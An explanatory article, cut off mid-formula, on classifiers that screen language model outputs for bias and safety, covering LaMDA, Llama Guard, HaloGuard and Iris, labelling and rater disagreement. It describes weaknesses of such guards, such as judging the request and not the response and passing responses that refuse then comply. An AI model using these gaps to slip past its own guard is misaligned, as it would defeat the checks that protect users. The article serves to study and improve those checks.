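# Testing language model responses for appropriateness before users see them

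## What an output test is and which biases it is meant to catch

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of human writing, and it also picks up the stereotypes and slanted assumptions in that writing. One remedy is an output test, an automatic check of a response that determines whether the user receives it. Developers usually build the test as a classifier, a model that outputs a score or a label instead of prose, and train it on responses that people have rated for appropriateness. A response is appropriate if it meets a written standard for its setting, which may cover safety, fairness, tone and social norms.

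*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives two answers from Google's dialogue model, LaMDA, to the question of which career is best for a woman. The raw model suggested "some sort of nursing", though it added that this depended on the user's taste. The finished system answered that it depended on interests, skills and personality, and asked what the user enjoyed doing. The finished system drafts several responses, and a classifier gives each one a safety score. The system discards drafts that score below a threshold, ranks the rest for quality and sends the best one. A draft about nursing would therefore reach the user only if it met the threshold and ranked first. If a system writes only one draft and that draft fails, it may have to send a refusal or a stock phrase instead. The two answers probably make the test look more effective than it is, since Google had also retrained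 the model that wrote the drafts.

Chatbots had such checks before LaMDA. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, called a separate classifier for unsafe language a classic method and credited it to earlier systems, including Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot. Their version, a "safety layer", checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's. If either failed the check, the chatbot sent a canned apology or proposed a new topic. The safety layer mainly targeted offensive language. To reduce gender bias, Xu and colleagues instead steered the chatbot towards replies with as few gendered words as possible. LaMDA's safety standard also covered unfair bias, which is harder for a classifier to detect than offensive language because a biased response can be polite.

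### How word counts become associations

Most of the bias enters in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, when the model learns to predict text from a large corpus (1.56 trillion words for LaMDA). Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples or ratings. For LaMDA, the human-rated data came to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data. Once the model is in service, it writes responses with its weights (the numerical settings that training adjusts) held fixed.

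*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) explains that a model can predict the next word well only if it learns which words typically go together, and that few researchers curate such large corpora with those associations in mind. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traced the association between gender and occupation from corpus to model. The researchers sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the open corpus used to train OLMo, and counted how often each job title shared a sentence with male or female words. Only 28 of the titles appeared more often with female words, and homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. When OLMo wrote about people in those jobs, its gender proportions followed those in the corpus, with a slightly lower share of women.

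A raw count misleads when a word is simply common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Suppose "nurse" appears in one sentence in 1,000 and "she" in one in 20. By chance alone, they would appear together in one sentence in 20,000. If they appear together in one sentence in 5,000 in the corpus, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is positive.

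Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used PMI to find out when the association forms. They measured which of two paired sentences a model found more probable, for example one describing Italy as full of lazy people or one describing it as full of diligent people. Then they checked whether the model favoured the stereotype more strongly where the association in the corpus was stronger. This relation was absent at the start of training but consistently significant from step 2,000 onward in both of the models they followed this closely. In one of them, OLMo 2 1B, bias scores rose most steeply within the first 7% or so of pre-training, when the model also gained basic competence in language. Yahia and colleagues conjecture that the bias and the competence come from the same statistics. If so, there is no separate "bias module" to remove. The correlations come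 from models of about one billion parameters, though, and the wider study stopped at 13 billion, so the timing may differ in much larger systems.

### Built in training, applied at delivery

Calling an output test a "post-training" remedy can confuse readers, because in AI research post-training is the stage of training that follows pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word this way, and lists post-training techniques separately from computing power spent when a model is used. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined the OLMo 3 model family, whose post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers with one labelled as better, and then reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

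Developers build an output test during fine-tuning, but the test runs when a response is about to reach the user. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, therefore classifies output filters under deployment and chatbot fine-tuning under training.

The test does not change the weights of the generator, the model that writes the response. If the test blocks the nursing draft and the user asks again tomorrow, the generator is just as likely to write about nursing, and the test has to block that draft too. This is strictly true when the test is a guard model, a separate model trained for the job. It is only partly true of LaMDA, because Google used one model both to write the drafts and to score them, so training it to score also adjusted the weights it used for writing.

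Developers can also use the same ratings to retrain the generator. Xu and colleagues called their version "baked-in" safety. They ran a classifier over the training conversations and, wherever it flagged a message, substituted a harmless reply for the one the chatbot would have learned. The finished chatbot did not need a classifier while running. Developers can improve a separate classifier without changing the chatbot, but it takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove it.

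Systems commonly filter training data and also screen outputs. Google ran LaMDA's classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data and fine-tuned the generator on the 800,000 that passed. It still screened the generator's drafts in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering safeguards in general, which it calls "defence-in-depth".

The evidence mostly suggests that retraining does not remove the associations that a test leaves in place. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Every stage of post-training raised the odds that the model would make the worker a woman, and the final odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. But the base model's stereotypes about particular occupations persisted.

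Yahia and colleagues studied the internal states of three families of small models. They scrambled the words that name the group, which weakens the model's stereotyped preference, then restored its internal state at one point and measured how much of the preference returned. A state copied from the retrained version of the model restored about as much of the preference as the model's own state did. Retraining evidently changes how often biased drafts appear, sometimes in an unintended direction, but leaves much of the underlying association in place, so there are still biased drafts for an output test to catch.

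### Keeling's proposal for medical chatbots

In *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, Keeling (2023) makes the case for using such a test against learned bias in particular. Keeling, who works at Google Research, considered chatbots for uses such as therapy and sexual health advice, and based the method on LaMDA. Crowdworkers hold conversations with the model, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke bad answers. Annotators mark the problematic responses and the type of problem, such as a religious stereotype. Developers then fine-tune the model to predict whether its own outputs are appropriate, and the system screens out those predicted to be inappropriate. Keeling called this "ethical fine-tuning", and in a footnote extended the term beyond output tests to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which retrains the generator.

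The alternative was to filter the training data, removing unwanted text before pre-training. Keeling preferred fine-tuning because a therapy chatbot must be able to discuss suicide, drug use or sex, and a model trained without any text about sex will be of little use to a patient who needs to talk about it. An output test can allow responses on these subjects while blocking those that handle them badly.

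Keeling acknowledges drawbacks to the proposal. Mental health professionals would presumably have to replace crowdworkers as labellers, which is expensive, and human labellers will think of only some of the ways a chatbot can go wrong with real patients. Someone must also choose the values that fine-tuning enforces, and it is unclear whether the aim should be neutrality or a viewpoint that most people in a plural society could accept. Keeling calls the method "promising", which seems fair, but the paper supports it only with an argument and the example of LaMDA, and reports no trial on a clinical chatbot.

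### Four kinds of bias

Medical regulators had mostly understood algorithmic bias as a measurable gap in performance, such as when a program for diagnosing skin conditions is less accurate on darker skin. Keeling pointed out that a language model can also be biased in what its words mean or imply, and described three forms without claiming the list was complete.

A stereotype association is a learned link between a group and a trait. The best-known example comes from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model. Abid and colleagues had it continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained words from a list of violent terms such as "shooting" or "bomb", compared with around 13 to 15% for Christians. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few memorized headlines, and a blocklist of known sentences would have missed most of the violent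 continuations.

*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found few violent continuations from InstructGPT, a later model that OpenAI had fine-tuned against biased and toxic output. The rate rose several-fold when the prompts used common names associated with each religion. A test for this kind of bias therefore has to recognise a group from indirect cues as well as from the group's name.

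Perspectival bias is a value judgement built into how a model uses or defines a word. Keeling borrows an example in which a model, asked what a family is, answers that it is a man and a woman who marry and have children. The answer leaves out same-sex couples, among others, though nothing in it is hostile. In a subtler medical example, a chatbot tells a patient that PrEP, a drug treatment that prevents HIV infection, is likely to cause a "mild" loss of kidney function. "Mild" suggests that the patient can ignore the risk, but whether they can depends on their own values and tolerance for risk.

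Semantic haze is a model's coarse representation of subjects that its pre-training text covered only thinly. BERT, an earlier Google model, places the United States well apart from other countries in its internal map of word meanings, but bunches the countries of the Global South together. Keeling imagines a teenager from a Christian family who asks a chatbot for advice because her boyfriend's Muslim family wants the couple to make *nikah*, the Islamic marriage contract. A model trained on little text about the custom may give her vague or false advice in an impeccable tone. A classifier fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model probably has the same gap, so it would struggle to detect the problem.

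Distributional bias is unequal treatment or depiction of groups that shows only when someone compares many responses. Thoppilan and colleagues raised it as a limitation of their own approach: LaMDA might rarely mention women as chief executives in conversations about management, even if no single response broke a rule. The skew can also run opposite to what people expect. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories that language models wrote about 106 occupations. More than 80% of the stories had female characters for 35 of the occupations, while more than 80% had male characters for only five.

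### Counting the errors

An output test can fail by flagging an acceptable response (a false positive) or by letting an inappropriate one through (a false negative). Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off between flagging so many safe messages that the conversation suffers and flagging so few unsafe ones that toxic language gets through. Nobody would want to talk to a chatbot that avoided giving offense by dodging every question.

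The table shows an invented test on 1,000 responses, of which 50 are inappropriate.

| | Inappropriate response | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Test flags it | 40 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) |
| Test lets it through | 10 (false negatives) | 930 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are inappropriate, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of inappropriate responses that the test flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Plain accuracy is a poor guide because a test that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time, compared with 97% for this test.

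Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) in a single figure, the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The test in the table has an F1 score of 0.73. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but Keeling notes that reasonable people with different attitudes to risk will want different weights. A clinic worried about harm to patients may accept many false positives in exchange for higher recall.

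Precision also depends on how common inappropriate responses are. If only 5 in 1,000 responses are inappropriate, the same test with the same error rates will catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 21 acceptable ones, so precision falls from 67% to about 16%. Precision measured on deliberately provocative prompts can therefore be much higher than precision on ordinary users' traffic.

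## Defining appropriateness and collecting the labels

Someone must decide which responses are inappropriate before anyone can count an output test's errors. If the written standard leaves out a kind of bias, or the people who rate the training responses don't flag it, the classifier probably won't flag it either.

### Safety as a minimum

Thoppilan and colleagues treat safety as part of the minimum for an appropriate response, and would measure politeness separately. In some cultures an overly formal chatbot only makes the user feel awkward, while in others the wrong tone matters much more. They conclude that no single set of rules about appropriateness can suit every setting.

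Keeling describes LaMDA's classifier as predicting whether a response is appropriate, but Google trained it on labels for safety and quality and left politeness for later work. A clinic that copied the procedure exactly would check for dangerous, biased or false responses but not for a brisk answer to a frightened patient.

In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), an early benchmark covering several countries and languages, raters label whether a response is culturally appropriate separately from whether it is safe, meaning whether it encourages or enables material harm, illegal acts or physical danger. The safety label also depends on the country, because raters judge danger and illegality within its legal and social context.

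### Where bias sits in the standard

For LaMDA, Google researchers wrote a list of rules that responses should never break. The rules have three headings: risks of harm, unjust impacts on people, and misinformation or opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. The rules on bias come under unjust impacts and cover characteristics such as race, religion, caste, disability and immigration status. They forbid slurs, comparisons of people to animals or disease, and stereotypes that promote hatred or attribute negative characteristics to a protected group.

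Suggesting nursing to a woman does neither. A rater could still mark it as an unjust impact, since Google did not mean its list of examples to be exhaustive, but nothing on the list resembles it. The same is true of defining a family as a married man and woman with children.

More recent standards often start from a list of hazards published by MLCommons, an independent organisation that runs AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (2025) lists 12 hazards, from violent crime to sexual content, and none of them is bias. The closest is hate, whose definition covers responses that demean or dehumanise people because of sensitive personal characteristics but does not mention stereotypes.

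Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, has 14 categories. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, 13 come from MLCommons and the last, abuse of tools that run computer code, was added. The thirteenth MLCommons hazard is elections, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) leaves out of its own list because that part of the standard is still unstable. Meta also widened the hate category, whose full description in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* rules out content that "perpetuates negative stereotypes", whether or not it is hateful.

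Researchers often put stereotypes in the hate category when they combine datasets. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, did this with a category called "social stereotypes and unfair discrimination". Merging the categories makes datasets easier to compare, but a classifier's hate score then doesn't show whether it catches polite stereotypes or only abuse. A longer list of categories is not necessarily more precise. The NVIDIA list described in *Nemotron Content Safety* has 22 categories, including one as broad as "Immoral/Unethical".

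The exact definition can matter more than the category. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) includes a draft specification of hate that defines a negative stereotype as a claim that a whole group shares an unfavourable trait. GPT-3's violent stories about two Muslims make no claim about Muslims in general, so a rater who followed this definition closely would pass each story.

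The standards also leave a gap on medical advice. LaMDA's rules and Llama Guard's default categories both forbid it, so either standard would block much of what Keeling's clinical chatbot is for. MLCommons lets developers switch this category off. When it is on, *AILuminate* accepts medical advice that comes with a disclaimer and tells raters not to consider whether the advice is true. A chatbot could call PrEP's effect on the kidneys "mild" and still pass if it recommended seeing a doctor. Vague or false advice caused by semantic haze would also pass if it came with a disclaimer.

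Developers can also give the classifier a written policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that anyone can download, takes a policy and a piece of text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this with the traditional method, in which a classifier has to infer what is allowed from many labelled examples.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy in four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the policy, and a few short examples of borderline cases. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It also recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person, particularly where regions or languages differ.

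With this approach, the test covers bias only if someone writes it into the policy. A clinic could forbid calling a side effect "mild" without giving its size, and add one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence about PrEP. It could revise the rule the next day without retraining the model. This flexible approach may be somewhat less accurate, since OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. The clinic would also need some labelled responses to check whether the model applied the rule as intended.

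### How Google labelled LaMDA's responses

Google collected about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, containing 48,000 turns. The participants were Google employees and paid crowdworkers, all from the United States. In natural conversations, they could raise any subject. In sensitive ones, they began with a subject they considered controversial or uncomfortable. In adversarial ones, they tried at every turn to provoke an unsafe reply, stopping after five exchanges if they had succeeded and after ten if they had not. Most participants found common problems but missed rarer ones.

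Before the main labelling, ten people tried out the form on 25 conversations each. Four specialists in fairness, machine learning and user experience judged 100 conversations, which gave Google reference answers for checking the crowdworkers' work. Three crowdworkers then labelled each of LaMDA's responses in the context of the conversation so far. They answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked whether the response violated each safety objective. A response passed only if at least two of the three answered "no" on every objective.

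Of the 48,348 labelled responses, 41,810 were safe. Only 2,560, or about 5%, had a label for bias, and these had to cover every protected group and every form of bias in the rules. Google then combined the objectives into a single safety score. Thoppilan and colleagues call this a key limitation because it leaves developers little room to weight the objectives differently.

The 116 labellers were fairly varied. About 41% were white, 27% Black and 15% Hispanic, while 4% were transgender and 4% were 65 or older. The published breakdown does not include religion, so readers can't tell how many of the people judging responses about Muslims were Muslim.

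### When the affected rater loses the vote

Suppose a user mentions that her new flatmate is Muslim, and the chatbot advises her to keep an eye on who visits. One of the three raters is Muslim and objects to the assumption behind the advice. The other two think the advice is sensible with any new flatmate.

| Does the response violate the objective? | Harm | Unjust impact | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
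| Muslim rater | No | Yes | No |
| Second rater | No | No | No |
| Third rater | No | No | No |
| Number of "no" answers | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Every column has at least two "no" answers, so the response passes and becomes a training example of a safe response, and its score does not reflect the objection.

This will happen often if the affected group is a small part of the pool. Suppose that a share p of the raters belong to the group, that all of them would object and that nobody else would. If the three raters are a random draw from a large pool, the chance that at least two of them object is:

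3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p at 15%, the share of Hispanic raters in Google's pool, the chance of two objections is about 6%. At least one rater would object to 39% of such responses, but 94% would pass. For a group that makes up 4% of the pool, the chance of two objections is about 0.5%.

LaMDA's rule also counts votes separately for each objective, so a response can pass even though two of the three raters found something wrong with it. If one rater objects to it as biased and another as misinformation, each objective still has two "no" answers.

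Developers could instead fail any response that at least one rater objects to, an option mentioned in a footnote to *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021). The Muslim rater's objection would then be enough to fail a response, but so would a careless rater's. If each rater wrongly objected to 5% of acceptable responses, independently of the others, this rule would fail about 14% of acceptable responses, while a majority rule would fail fewer than 1%.

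### How much raters disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

Welbl and colleagues asked at least three people to rate the toxicity of each of several hundred passages written by language models. Toxicity meant language rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.49 for the standard model's passages, meaning the raters disagreed about half as much as chance would predict. Welbl and colleagues call this fair agreement, comparable to earlier work. They excluded subtler harms such as stereotypes, and raters may well agree less about those.

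Thoppilan and colleagues did not examine how LaMDA's raters disagreed, but a later group went back to the same conversations. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, all of them attempts to provoke the chatbot. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and the rest were "unsure". *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.24 for this dataset.

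That paper compared five datasets, and raters agreed most about politeness, with an alpha of 0.44. They agreed less about safety, so we can't assume that people share a view of it. The comparison is rough, though, because the datasets contain different kinds of text and DICES consists of conversations likely to divide people.

Safety experts at Google also labelled the 350 conversations. Aroyo and colleagues found that the expert label differed from the crowd's majority label for 34% of them. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" for 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened for 4%. A majority vote therefore seems to set a lenient standard. But the experts came from the group that writes Google's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying company policy more strictly rather than spotting harms that others had missed.

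The evidence is mixed on whether raters' demographic groups explain most of their disagreements, in which case a balanced pool would solve much of the problem. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found that demographics predicted ratings only weakly in DICES, but much better in a larger dataset on toxicity, where age mattered most. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), earlier studies found that raters' moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographics do. Collecting that information is expensive. The paper's own analysis found that culture mattered even in datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement.

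Raters' political views can also affect their labels. *NUTMEG* (2025) cites a finding that conservative raters are less likely to label anti-Black language as toxic, so a pool balanced by race and age could still be politically skewed. Some disagreement is simply error, as when a rater rushes or misreads an unfamiliar dialect. A developer who looks only at the votes cannot easily tell an error from a sincere objection.

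### Whose standard should apply

Neither better raters nor fine-tuning would settle Keeling's question of whether to aim for neutrality or for a broadly acceptable view, although fine-tuning can make a classifier enforce either.

A chatbot can sometimes be neutral. For example, it can state how much PrEP is likely to reduce kidney function and let the patient decide whether that is mild. Defining "family" neutrally is much harder. Any definition that either includes or excludes same-sex couples will contradict some people's beliefs, because some people believe that only a man and a woman can form a family and others disagree. Refusing to define the word does little to help the person who asked.

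Google aimed for something closer to broad acceptability. It tried to choose objectives that capture widely shared values, although Thoppilan and colleagues concede that no single set of objectives and labels can accommodate cultures whose norms conflict. MLCommons also presents its physical and nonphysical hazards, which include hate, as a minimum for every region and expects some developers to be stricter. A shared standard works best for things that nearly everyone rejects, such as helping someone build a bomb. Perspectival bias tends to concern subjects people disagree about, which a standard acceptable to everyone may leave out.

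A vote among raters can also be wrong, because it records only what most of them noticed or minded. The Muslim rater in the flatmate example may have been right. In *AILuminate*, MLCommons tells raters to apply the policy whatever their personal views. That should make labels more consistent, but it lets the people who write the policy choose the values. MLCommons also tells raters to assume good intent when a response is truly ambiguous, so they are likely to label a subtly biased response as acceptable.

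One possible reply is to involve the people the system will affect. Thoppilan and colleagues recommend including relevant communities in collecting and labelling data, which they call "participatory finetuning". *Pluralis v0.1* shows how difficult it can be to find representative raters. Its annotators had to be fully bilingual in English and the local language. Nine research partners, who were also co-authors, labelled the responses to Korean-language prompts, and the median age of the Tamil-language raters was 28. These raters know the local culture, but they may have little in common with an older user who speaks no English.

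Developers could also keep several standards. *NUTMEG* estimates a separate correct label for each relevant group of raters, while trying to discount mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour. The response in the flatmate example could then be inappropriate by Muslim raters' standard and acceptable by others'. Developers would need to know raters' backgrounds and collect enough ratings from each group. They would also have to decide which group's label to use for each user. Using the label from the user's own group would be a poor solution in the flatmate example, because the user is not Muslim and the advice insults her flatmate.

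Keeling expects medical chatbots to need expert labelling, which would take a lot of time. Three labels for each of LaMDA's 48,348 responses come to about 145,000 judgements. Raters in the 350-conversation DICES study typically took two minutes per conversation, and at that speed the work would take about 4,800 hours. LaMDA's form was different, so this is only a rough estimate.

Clinical training does not guarantee an unbiased label either. Keeling cites evidence that health records are more likely to describe Black patients in negative terms such as "non-compliant", and considers it plausible that clinicians' biases affect what they write. A clinician who uses such language in notes may not object when a chatbot uses it. Professionals are probably still the right people to judge whether a reply about suicide is dangerous, but patients may be more likely to notice that a reply is insulting.

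### Labels written by models

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use models to label responses. MLCommons considers human judgement the best source of labels in most cases, but uses an automatic evaluator because people cannot rate every response at the scale of its benchmark. The evaluator still depends on human annotators for its "ground truth". If those annotators fail to flag a politely worded stereotype, the evaluator will probably fail to flag it too, and so will any classifier trained on the evaluator's labels.

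Some researchers ask a model to imitate different raters. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) gave language models a user's question and a demographic description, and asked them to judge whether the question was safe, without providing an outside list of hazards. Such a judgement depends on what the model learned in pre-training about safety and about the group described. A model that associates Muslims with violence would be a poor substitute for the Muslim rater in the flatmate example.

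Models can also help write the standard. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* presents a specification of hate produced by a system of several AI agents. The researchers built the system because defining such concepts by hand takes so much work that developers often skip it. A person can check a one-page definition far more easily than 100,000 labels, so having models write the definition may be safer than having them do the rating. The person would still have to notice that the definition leaves out stories about individuals.

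Automatic labels can be wrong, as Welbl and colleagues found when they scored text from language models with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments that people had rated. After strong measures to make the models less toxic, human raters found acceptable most of the passages that Perspective still rated as likely to be toxic. A disproportionate number of these false positives mentioned an identity, such as being gay. A new classifier trained with these scores as labels would have learned to flag many of the same harmless passages.

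## Building the classifier that tests a response

After collecting labelled responses, developers choose what kind of model to train on them. LaMDA used the same model to generate and score responses, but most developers now use a separate guard model. Some guard models output a score immediately, while others generate reasoning first. Some take a policy as input along with each response.

### The generator as its own judge

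A language model can only continue text, so Thoppilan and colleagues turned each rating into text for LaMDA to continue. Each training example contained the conversation so far, a marker, LaMDA's response, the name of an attribute and the rating. In one example, a user asks "What's up?" and LaMDA replies "not much". The text ends with "unsafe" and a 0, meaning the reply is safe. Another copy of the same exchange ends with "sensible" and a 1.

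In pre-training, a model learns from its error on every word. Here, Google counted only the error on the rating:

loss = −log P(rating | context, response, attribute)

If the correct rating is 0 and LaMDA gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If LaMDA gives it a probability of only 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and training changes the weights much more. More than 6,000 of the rated responses were unsafe, so training LaMDA on their wording as well as their ratings could have taught it to write similar responses.

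In service, the same probability becomes the safety score. The system adds the word "unsafe" to a finished draft and reads off the probability that LaMDA would continue with 0. LaMDA has already processed the conversation and the draft, so each score takes only a few extra tokens. The quality ranking works the same way with other attribute names:

quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

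Google gave sensibleness triple weight because that worked well on all its measures. A clinic with politeness ratings could presumably add "polite" as another attribute without building a second model.

Self-scoring also lets the test use everything the generator learned in training, which is a lot for a model as large as LaMDA. But a developer who retrains the generator has to check the scores again, and one who rents a model from another company usually cannot train it to score its own responses.

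### A separate guard model

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, set the basic design that later guard models extended. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes Llama Guard's approach as classification by following instructions. The model applies a list of risk categories to a conversation, and it can check both requests and responses. WildGuard, for example, extended this design by also labeling whether a response is a refusal, because the same request can lead to a refusal or a harmful answer, and the two need opposite labels.

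Guards of this type write their verdict as text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which checks only requests, picks the most probable label from a fixed set, and each label combines a verdict with a policy category. For HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues replaced the written label with a scoring head, a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state into a probability:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

h is a list of 1,024 numbers representing the text so far, and W and b are weights learned in training. Multiplying h by W and adding b gives one number for "safe" and one for "unsafe", and softmax converts them into probabilities that add to 1. The change lets the guard score a response while the generator is still writing it, since producing a whole label after every token would be too slow.

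Iris Content Guard, from the AI company Reflection, has a scoring head that gives a response a score for each of 14 categories of harm. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) describe how they made the guard by removing parts of a larger language model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state at each of its 32 layers and found that layer 18 predicted violations better than the last layer. They therefore discarded the final 14 layers, which probably do more to choose the next word than to represent what the text means. They also removed half of the model's "experts", specialised sub-networks of which only a few are active for any one token. The finished guard has 28.7 billion parameters but uses 3.2 billion per token.

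A jury of language models labelled 60,361 training records for Iris. On a sample of responses, the jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time. On another 106,978 records, which had no labels, Iris learned to reproduce a larger model's probabilities, a technique called distillation. Unlike a plain "unsafe" label, a probability of 0.6 shows that a case is borderline.

The categories also overlapped. A response labelled as fraud may also help with other crimes, even if nobody ticked that box, so treating every empty box as a "no" would train the guard on some wrong labels. Ovalle and colleagues therefore took at most one "no" from each harmful record, always for an unrelated category, and ignored the other empty boxes. Developers who add a bias category to an existing dataset would face the same problem, because earlier raters may have labelled a biased response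 only as misinformation.

A separate guard has to read the whole exchange again, but a small one can do this with little computation. Ovalle and colleagues estimate that the main computation takes two operations per active parameter for each token. By that rule, generating three extra tokens with LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters, takes about 0.8 trillion operations. A guard the size of HaloGuard 2.0, with 0.8 billion parameters, needs about 1.1 trillion to read an exchange of 700 tokens. That is only about 0.3 trillion more, and a developer can use the guard with any generator.

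### Teaching the boundary with matched pairs

Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 on 584,575 English responses that they generated with language models. They started from a "constitution" of 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and took requests from the data for HaloGuard 1.0. They used models with ordinary safety training to generate refusals and cautious answers, and models with weakened safety training to generate harmful ones. Using several models made it harder for the classifier to rely on one model's writing style.

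The first stage used 478,532 of these responses. About 55% came from the harmful part of the constitution, 38% covered dangerous subjects in an acceptable way (a history of chemical warfare, for example), and 7% were ordinary. Lenin and colleagues labelled each response on its own content, so a refusal of a harmful request counted as safe. Only 30% of the responses were unsafe.

The guard could still do well in training by classifying the request and ignoring the response, because nearly 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of responses, one safe and one unsafe, to the same request. The guard flagged only the unsafe response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. A guard that classified the responses badly would sometimes have made that mistake, so this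 one had probably learned to classify the request instead.

Topic words can create a similar shortcut. Suppose that 90% of the training responses that name a certain nerve agent are unsafe. A classifier that uses only the name can give each of these responses a 0.9 probability of being unsafe, for an average loss of about 0.33. If the training data instead consists of matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response that both name the nerve agent, the best this classifier can do is predict 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. To get a lower loss, a classifier has to use something that differs between the two responses, such as whether one gives usable instructions.

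For the second stage, Lenin and colleagues studied the guard's mistakes on their own development data and on six public benchmarks. They reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version made on the benchmarks and judged about two thirds to be real mistakes. The rest came mainly from wrong benchmark labels or differences between a benchmark's policy and their own. They sorted the real mistakes into patterns, such as flagging "coke" when it meant the drink, or passing a response that refused and then complied. From these patterns they generated 106,043 corrective responses, almost evenly split between safe and unsafe.

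Each safe response had an unsafe counterpart that answered the same request with similar vocabulary and length. In an earlier experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. This halved the false positive rate but cut recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard had begun to classify whole topics as safe.

The same model also had to write both members of each matched pair. When different models wrote them, accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think this is partly because the guard had learned to recognise each model's style.

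They then fine-tuned a copy of the first guard on the corrective data and averaged its weights with the original's. Average F1 on the six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. Training took less than six hours on two graphics processors.

The gain is probably smaller on unfamiliar conversations, because Lenin and colleagues built the corrective data partly around mistakes on the same benchmarks they tested on, though the data contained no copies of the benchmark items. They also chose the guard's thresholds on those benchmarks, but choosing them on half of each benchmark and testing on the other half lowered the average F1 only to 83.3. On one of the benchmarks, WildGuardTest, the guard missed 30.1% of the harmful responses, slightly more than the 28.7% it missed before.

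HaloGuard 2.0 would be a poor test for bias, because its constitution treats a rude response as safe unless it gives practical help with something harmful. Its method of training on paired responses could still be useful. Suppose a woman who likes biology asks for career advice. One response suggests nursing because women are caring, and its twin suggests nursing because she enjoys biology. A classifier that relied on the words "woman" and "nursing" would have to block both or pass both. By training on the pair, the classifier learns that the problem is inferring a career from her gender. But developers would need many such pairs for each group and stereotype, and raters may disagree about which twins are acceptable.

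### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict, which ought to help with difficult cases. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, questions whether it helps with responses. Na built ResponseGuard, which condenses the request, the response and any image into a single list of numbers. It then compares this list with two learned reference points for safe responses and four for harmful ones:

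p(harmful) = σ(z_harmful − z_safe)

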